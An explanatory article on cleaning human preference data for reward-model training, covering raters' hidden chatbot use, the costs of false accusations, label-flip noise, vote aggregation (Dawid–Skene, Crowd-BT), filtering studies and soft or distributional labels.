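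According to Prolific's *How do I prevent AI generated responses in my study?*, the platform's check for people using AI covers only free-text questions, while its check for fully automated bots covers every question type. Yet Sehgal and colleagues found choices, ratings or exact answers in 53 per cent of AI-assisted submissions. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) prohibited AI, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied the text of an item. The last measure would miss a rater who used AI on a phone, and could flag someone who was only looking up a word.

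Speed is a poor indicator of AI use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 28 of the 44 researchers who had seen AI-written responses listed unusually fast work among the signs. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI were, if anything, slower, taking a median of 607 seconds against 372 for everyone else.

Asking raters to explain their choices produces text to examine, but a rater may have a chatbot write the explanation and still make the choice themselves. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67 per cent of suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91 per cent of other respondents. The chatbots the researchers tested got the question right, so some suspected users had probably clicked carelessly themselves and used a chatbot only for their text.

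Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, proposed a method that needs only the choices. The company has a language model label the same comparisons and sorts them by the model's choice. Within each group, it compares how often a rater agrees with others on the same item and on different items:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree on the same item}) - P(\text{agree across different items})$$

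In comparisons where the model chose A, two raters who copied it would always choose A. They would agree 100 per cent of the time, whether on the same item or different ones, and score zero. Two careful raters might each choose A 70 per cent of the time in these comparisons. They would agree across different items 58 per cent of the time by chance, but perhaps 66 per cent of the time on the same item, because they noticed some of the same cases where B was better. Their score would be the difference, 0.08.

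The researchers tested this on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, replacing some of the raters with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, guessed, or nearly always gave the most common label. A randomly chosen real rater outscored a randomly chosen cheater 85 per cent of the time, compared with 65 to 70 per cent for simpler methods. However, the simulated copiers used the same model as the company and copied every label. The method also gives low scores to honest raters whose taste happens to match the model's or is unlike anyone else's.

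Attempts to stop raters from using AI have had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific to avoid AI and none appeared to use it, though the drop from four people to none could be chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use, but it was still at least 28 per cent, and 29 per cent of the responses were then irrelevant or as short as "yes". *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) suggests paying a larger bonus for correct answers where the AI is unsure and independent judgment is most useful. For preference labels, this would work only on items with a settled answer.

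### The cost of a false accusation

Prolific's *Authenticity checks* reports that the company's check for AI-written text wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of honest work in testing. Even at that rate, many flags will be wrong if honest submissions greatly outnumber assisted ones. If 1 per cent of 10,000 submissions involve AI, a check that catches all 100 will also flag about 59 honest ones, so more than a third of its flags will be wrong. If 84 per cent involve AI, as on Mechanical Turk in Xu and Malkin's survey, almost every flag will be right. A rater who does 100 honest submissions has about a 45 per cent chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent.

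Failed attention checks are also weak evidence of cheating. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes criticism of researchers who treated these failures as proof of bots, even though honest people often fail the checks.

Much of the burden of a flag falls on the worker. Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* describes a flag as a signal for the researcher to review. Workers whose submissions are rejected must first contest the decision with the researcher, and Prolific's support team can't lift or shorten a temporary restriction. Among the 44 researchers who had seen AI-written responses, 39 per cent had rejected submissions, 39 per cent had blocked workers, and 16 per cent had withheld payment. These researchers often had no evidence beyond writing style.

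When a project detects cheating by looking for disagreement with other raters, falsely accusing raters also removes unusual tastes from the dataset, and the remaining raters learn to choose whatever seems safest.

Too much leniency is also a problem, because raters have little reason to follow a rule that nobody enforces. Workers in Sehgal and colleagues' study received payment for 99.6 per cent of their AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions clearly prohibited AI and a payment decision was on record.

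A reasonable compromise is to pay for doubtful work but keep it out of the training data until someone has looked at more of the rater's labels. This costs money, as the pronoun study found, but if the decision is wrong, the company loses a few labels and the rater still gets paid. Waiting for more evidence is also less risky than it sounds, because the people who do most of the damage submit enough work for a project to notice a pattern. The 21 heaviest users in Sehgal and colleagues' study averaged more than 200 assisted submissions each.

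## Combining, weighting and discarding labels

A project that has set aside a rater's doubtful labels can delete them, give them less weight, combine them with other raters' labels, or train on them anyway. The best choice depends on how much harm wrong labels do, and random mistakes do much less harm than mistakes that raters share.

### What errors do to a reward model

Suppose a share $p$ of careful raters would choose answer A, and accidents reverse each label with probability $e$. The share of labels that favour A is then

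$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)p$$

If 60 per cent of careful raters prefer A and accidental errors reverse one label in five, 56 per cent of the labels still favour A. The reward model learns a reward difference of 0.24 instead of 0.41, but it still ranks the answers correctly. With enough labels, it would rank them correctly at any error rate below 50 per cent.

The number of labels needed rises quickly with the flip rate $e$, though. Flips multiply the distance between $p$ and an even split by $1-2e$, so measuring a small preference as precisely as without flips takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20 per cent, 6 times at 30 per cent and 25 times at 40 per cent.

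More labels don't correct a bias that the raters share, such as the length bias in the earlier example. They would only increase the reward model's confidence that the longer answer was better. Testing the model on more labels from the same raters wouldn't expose the problem, because those labels contain the same bias.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how label errors affect small models. They trained a reward model on human labels, treated its choices as correct, and reversed some of them. They then trained a smaller language model on these labels using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not require a separate reward model. At flip rates below 30 per cent, ten extra percentage points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate against its starting point by less than ten points.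 Above 40 per cent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The formula may explain the difference, since going from 20 to 30 per cent removes a third of the remaining signal, while going from 40 to 50 per cent removes all of it.

Later tests show that accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, can hide the damage from wrong labels. In Wu's experiment, mentioned earlier, reversing 10 per cent of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. But the average gap between the rewards of chosen and rejected answers halved at a flip rate of 16 per cent in the smaller of two reward models and 33 per cent in the larger one. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and random flips mostly leave that unchanged. The smaller gap matters because doubling every reward to restore it would also double the reward model's estimation errors.

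Wu then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers. The model trained with half the labels reversed picked answers no better than random ones, as judged by the model trained on the original labels. But the score it gave its own picks rose steadily as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only that score would have thought the picks were improving.

Flip rates from different studies aren't always comparable. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3 per cent to 80.4, 75.7 and 72.2 per cent when 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the training labels were random. A random label is right about half the time, so 75 per cent random labels corresponds to a flip rate of only about 38 per cent.

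The harm from wrong labels also depends on which comparisons they affect. When Wu reversed the labels on the closest 30 per cent of comparisons, the signal almost disappeared, whereas reversing the clearest 30 per cent left most of it. Gao and colleagues found that errors concentrated on close comparisons did about as much harm as errors spread evenly. The results probably differ because Gao's simulated raters at worst chose at random on close comparisons, while Wu reversed every label on them, which teaches the opposite preference.

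### Three votes on one comparison, or one vote on three

If three raters are each right 72 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority is right with probability

$$0.72^3 + 3 \times 0.72^2 \times 0.28 \approx 0.81$$

In OpenAI's 2020 project, using the majority vote of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72 per cent for a single rater to only 77 per cent.

The researchers may have been as fallible as the raters. If every rater and researcher independently picks the better summary 83 per cent of the time, any two of them agree 72 per cent of the time. A majority of three raters would be right 92 per cent of the time but would match a researcher only 78 per cent of the time, because the researcher would often be wrong. Voting would then have improved the labels much more than the 5-point gain in agreement suggests.

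Alternatively, the researchers may always have been right, and the raters may have made the same mistakes as one another. Suppose all the raters took the same misleading shortcut on 22 per cent of comparisons, and were independently right 92 per cent of the time on the rest. One rater would match the researchers 72 per cent of the time, and a majority of three 77 per cent. Voting would have removed most of the independent mistakes but none of the shared ones, so adding ten more raters would hardly help. A fairer test would compare the votes with answers the researchers had agreed on through discussion.

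Voting also uses up labels that could have gone to new comparisons. Since the number of labels a project needs grows with $1/(1-2e)^2$, a label that is right with probability $a$ is worth roughly $(2a-1)^2$ of a perfect one. Three separate labels at 72 per cent accuracy are together worth 0.58 of a perfect label, while combining three such labels by majority vote gives one label at 81 per cent, worth 0.38. Labelling three comparisons once each should therefore give a reward model about 50 per cent more information, and it covers a wider range of prompts. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found that, for evaluation on a fixed budget, rating more documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many twice.

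*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three raters judged each comparison, and the researchers tested reward models trained on three versions of the labels. The table gives the accuracy of the models that compare two answers directly.

| Training labels | Tested on one random label per item | Tested on unanimous items |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained baseline) | 59.1% | 67.1% |
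| Unanimous items only | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All three labels, including conflicts | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One label per item, picked at random | 60.7% | 72.5% |

The second and third labels hardly improved training, but they made a large difference to testing. If a fraction $e$ of the test labels is wrong, the measured gain in accuracy is $1-2e$ times the real gain, so with 28 per cent wrong, a 5-point improvement would look like 2.2 points. It therefore makes sense to buy several votes for test sets and gold-standard items, and one vote for most training items. An exception is specialist work in which a good prompt costs more than a label.

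How a project combines votes can also change the result. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar labels and rounded to the nearest whole number. If two raters find the second answer slightly better (+1) and one finds the first slightly better (−1), the average of 0.33 rounds to a tie, whereas a majority vote would favour the second answer. They did not train their reward models on ties, so they would not have used this pair.

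### Estimating raters and answers together

A simple majority vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. Weighting the votes requires knowing who is careful, but without gold-standard items, we can only judge raters against answers that are themselves uncertain. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the raters' reliability and the correct answers together, by alternating between the two.

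In this small example, five raters judge six comparisons:

| Comparison | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | A | B | B | A |
| Rater 2 | A | B | A | B | B | A |
| Rater 3 | A | B | A | A | A | B |
| Rater 4 | B | A | A | B | B | B |
| Rater 5 | A | A | B | B | B | B |
| Majority | A | B | A | B | B | B |

A simple version of the method gives each rater a single accuracy:

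1. Take the majority answers as a first guess.
2. Score the raters against them. Raters 1 and 2 match five of the six answers, and the others match four.
3. Recount the votes. A rater with accuracy $a$ multiplies the odds of their chosen answer by $a/(1-a)$, which is 5 for raters 1 and 2 and 2 for the others. On comparison 6, the odds in favour of A are $(5 \times 5)/(2 \times 2 \times 2) \approx 3.1$, so A now has a 76 per cent chance of being right, although three of the five raters chose B.
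4. Score the raters again, counting each answer by its probability. Raters 1 and 2 rise to 93 per cent, and the others fall to between 53 and 55 per cent.
5. Repeat until the numbers settle. After one more round, A has a 99 per cent chance on comparison 6.

The full method gives each rater a table of error rates (a confusion matrix). This is useful for labels such as "harmful", where one rater may flag nearly everything and another almost nothing. It is less useful for comparisons where the responses appear in random order, because few raters wrongly pick A more often than they wrongly pick B. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates these tables from conflicting preference labels and weights the training data by its raters' reliability.

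The method needs several raters to label the same items, which most preference projects can't afford for every item. A project could estimate each rater's accuracy on a shared pool, such as the 10 to 20 per cent of items that OpenAI used for calibration, and use that estimate to weight the rater's other labels.

These steps don't check the answers themselves. The method treats raters 1 and 2 as reliable because they always agree, so it would treat two people who copied their answers from the same chatbot as equally reliable.

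### Crowd-BT and minority tastes

Crowd-BT, from 2013, adds rater reliability to the Bradley–Terry model. If rater $k$ has reliability $\eta_k$, the probability that this rater prefers A is

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \eta_k\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

This is the flip formula with a separate flip rate, $1-\eta_k$, for each rater. For the goldfish poems, whose rewards differ by 0.8, a rater with reliability 0.9 should choose the rhymed poem 65 per cent of the time, and one with reliability 0.6 should choose it 54 per cent of the time. At 0.5, the rater's labels have no effect on the rewards. Below 0.5, each label counts as evidence for the other answer, which is right for a rater who has read the scale backwards.

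Unlike the Dawid–Skene method, Crowd-BT can learn from comparisons that only one person judged, as long as the same answers also appear in other people's comparisons. A reward model can also connect different people's comparisons through answers that are similar but not identical.

Both methods assume that each comparison has one right answer, or each answer one true reward, for everybody, so they can mistake a minority taste for poor work. Suppose 80 per cent of prompts are routine and the rest come from users who are upset. On routine prompts, every careful rater matches the consensus 90 per cent of the time. On the others, most raters prefer answers that give information, but a minority prefer sympathy and match the consensus only 10 per cent of the time. A minority rater's overall accuracy, $a$, is then 74 per cent, which reduces the weight of their vote, $\ln(a/(1-a))$, from 2.2 to 1.0.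 Their votes on routine prompts, such as programming questions, count for less than half as much as other raters' votes because they prefer sympathetic answers to upset users.

If all the prompts came from upset users, Crowd-BT could give the minority raters a reliability below 0.5 and treat their votes as evidence for the opposite preference. Estimating reliability separately for each type of prompt would protect their votes on programming prompts but not their views on sympathy.

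Whether a label that differs from the designers' judgment is an error depends on what the project wants from its raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that InstructGPT and the 2020 summarisation project treated raters as an extension of the designers' judgment. In that case, such a label is an error even if the rater is sincere. If raters are supposed to represent users, the project should count the same label as a vote.

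### Weighting single comparisons

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) estimates the reliability of each comparison instead of each rater. Every label starts with a weight of 1 and keeps it if the model favors the same response or only mildly favors the other one. If the model strongly favors the other response, the weight falls, and if it reaches zero, the model trains on the reversed label.

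They also proved a limit on how well any such method can work with one label per comparison. Suppose we know the true reward difference $d$ and initially think a flip is as likely as not. Our best guess about whether a label was flipped is still wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

For the goldfish poems, that is 31 per cent. It falls below 1 per cent only when the difference reaches about 4.6, where 99 raters in 100 would agree. So no algorithm can reliably tell a mistake from an honest minority choice on close comparisons without more labels.

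In fine-tuning tests with 10 to 30 per cent of labels flipped, the method's win rate did not fall as flips increased, and the method beat ordinary DPO trained on the unflipped labels. But the proof that it finds the flips assumes that the first model already tends to favour the better answer. If raters share a bias towards long answers, the first model will have it too, and the method may reduce the weight of labels that favour a good short answer. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates the chance of a flip from features of the comparison, including length. This could correct for such a bias, but only if the model can estimate how much of the preference for longer answers is mistaken.

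### Why filtering failed in 2020

OpenAI found in 2020 that filtering its labels generally made the reward model less accurate. Dropping low-confidence labels lowered accuracy, and leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not improve it.

A simple calculation makes this less surprising. Suppose a project averages $n$ labels with signal $s = 2a-1$ and adds $m$ weaker ones with signal $t$. The ratio of signal to noise is proportional to

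$$\frac{ns + mt}{\sqrt{n+m}}$$

Adding a small batch raises this ratio whenever $t$ is more than half of $s$. If most raters are right 72 per cent of the time, their signal is 0.44, so adding a weaker rater's labels improves the average if that rater is right more than 61 per cent of the time. OpenAI's least proficient raters matched the researchers about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest comparisons. With suitable weights, even a rater who was right 55 per cent of the time would help a little.

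The calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent. A rater who always picks the longer answer may be right 65 per cent of the time and still do harm, because their mistakes all favour longer answers.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the same OpenAI data to test whether comparisons with high agreement make better training items. They trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set that matched the range of agreement in the original data, and a random sample. The set that matched the original range produced the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst.

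The researchers also compared each reward model's scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
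| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model seems to have learned to spot factual errors from the unanimous comparisons, and to have learned more about coherence and relevance from the mixed set. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that raters agree most when one answer is obviously worse, so a model trained only on such pairs may learn superficial signs of quality.

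The random sample did nearly as well overall as the mixed set, which had a similar spread of agreement. The test items were also a random sample, which favours training sets with the usual mix of easy and hard items. The experiment is therefore better evidence against keeping only unanimous items than for deliberately balancing levels of agreement.

### Gains from filtering public datasets

More recent studies of public preference data have found large benefits from cleaning. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, training an 8-billion-parameter language model on each cleaned version. The best method removed a comparison when most of a committee of six reward models disagreed with its label. On Anthropic's dialogues, this raised the trained model's average score, as measured by a separate reward model, from 6.0 to 7.3. Reversing the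 labels instead of removing the comparisons usually did worse, and on one safety dataset it cut the score from 6.3 to 3.2.

Yeh and Li read 50 of the comparisons that the committee had rejected in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. If the labels on these comparisons are right, removing the comparisons still helps, but reversing the labels only adds errors. A method that ignored the labels and kept the prompts with the most topic tags also raised the score on Anthropic's dialogues, to 6.7. Some of the benefit attributed to removing wrong labels may therefore come from removing poor prompts.

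HelpSteer2 had already been through NVIDIA's filters, and 8 of the 13 methods lowered the score there.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger set of public comparisons, drawn from more than 40 sources. In an early test, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on a reward model trained on a small, carefully chosen set. Adding more curated pairs continued to help. Reversing discarded labels also helped, unlike in most of Yeh and Li's tests. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues reversed a label only when checks by people or models favoured the rejected answer.

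They also compared three ways of having people check labels. Reviewers who saw only the conversation and two answers improved the average benchmark score by 0.4 points. Adding guidance written for each item raised the gain to 1.1 points, and allowing search engines, code execution and AI assistants raised it to 3.2. The 0.4-point gain could be chance, because the same reviewers labelled a different set of comparisons under each condition, and reward models trained on those sets before the review already differed by up to 0.6 points. Having people recheck labels may therefore add very little if they don't have better information.

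*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) compared random samples with samples of the same size chosen by a reward model, which separates the effect of quality from that of quantity. Filtering with the reward model helped some datasets a great deal and others much less.

These findings differ from OpenAI's for at least three reasons. First, OpenAI had trained its raters and discussed hard cases with them, so many of the remaining disagreements were probably close calls. Second, public datasets also contain broken prompts and labels from weak AI models. Third, OpenAI had about 65,000 comparisons, so each deletion was a greater loss than it would be for a project with millions of pairs, which can discard half of them and still have plenty.

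The studies also measured success differently. OpenAI tested its reward models on human labels, while Yeh and Li relied mainly on another reward model and GPT-4o, with a human check on just 50 prompts. If the models that filter the labels and the model that scores the result all favour long answers, removing raters who dislike long answers will look like an improvement. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) found that training on the 30 per cent of a small AI model's labels in which it was most confident worked better than training on all its labels or on human labels. But that paper also measured accuracy against a reward model's choices.

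*RLTHF* (2025) comes closest to contradicting OpenAI directly. It reversed the 20 per cent of labels in OpenAI's summarisation data that disagreed with a model's, and the language model trained on the reversed labels improved. The paper then treated the reversed labels as correct in all its experiments, discarding the raters' original choices on those items.

A project can test its filter by holding back comparisons that several raters have judged, and by having people judge the trained models' outputs without using the filtering model. It should also check whose labels the filter removes. Ghafouri and colleagues report that dropping inconsistent raters from their harm-rating study changed 18.6 per cent of majority verdicts.

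### Keeping the disagreement

A project with several labels per comparison can train on the split itself. Soft labels replace "A won" with the share $q$ of raters who chose A, and the penalty becomes

$$-q \ln P - (1-q)\ln(1-P)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the reward model gives to A. The penalty is smallest when $P = q$. Seven raters split four to three over the wedding summaries, so the model aims for a reward difference of $\ln(4/3) \approx 0.29$. A majority label would push it to make the difference as large as possible.

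Training on all seven labels separately has the same effect as training on the soft label, because the seven penalties add up to seven times the soft label's penalty. The *CharacterFlywheel* model that trained on all the conflicting labels was therefore in effect learning from soft labels. It did about as well as the model that saw a single random label per item. Over thousands of items, random labels contain the same proportions. Soft labels mainly improve on majority labels, which are the same for a 51–49 split as for a unanimous choice.

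Small panels make preferences look more certain than they are. If three raters all choose A, $q$ is 1, although three people would often agree by chance even if raters overall were more evenly split. A common correction adds one imaginary vote for each side, which gives $q = 4/5$ and a target difference of 1.39.

Soft labels record how much people disagreed but not who disagreed. Gooding and Mansoor describe earlier work in which Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained one model to predict each rater's labels separately. This preserves patterns such as one group always favouring sympathy. Training such a model requires rater identities and enough labels from each person.

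Distributional reward models give each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. Suppose 70 per cent of users would rate an answer 1 and the rest −1, while everyone would rate a blander answer 0.3. The first answer has the higher average, 0.4, so an ordinary reward model would score it higher. A developer who cares most about the least satisfied 30 per cent of users would choose the second, but can do so only if the reward model records how the rewards vary.

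One label per comparison is not enough to learn that spread reliably, because raters can split the same way whether they hold firm opposing preferences or are mostly indifferent. To tell these cases apart, a project needs the same raters to judge related or repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues add that modeling each rater's tastes makes sense only if those tastes are stable. If one rater scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, the model will learn to reproduce all three scores as considered opinions.
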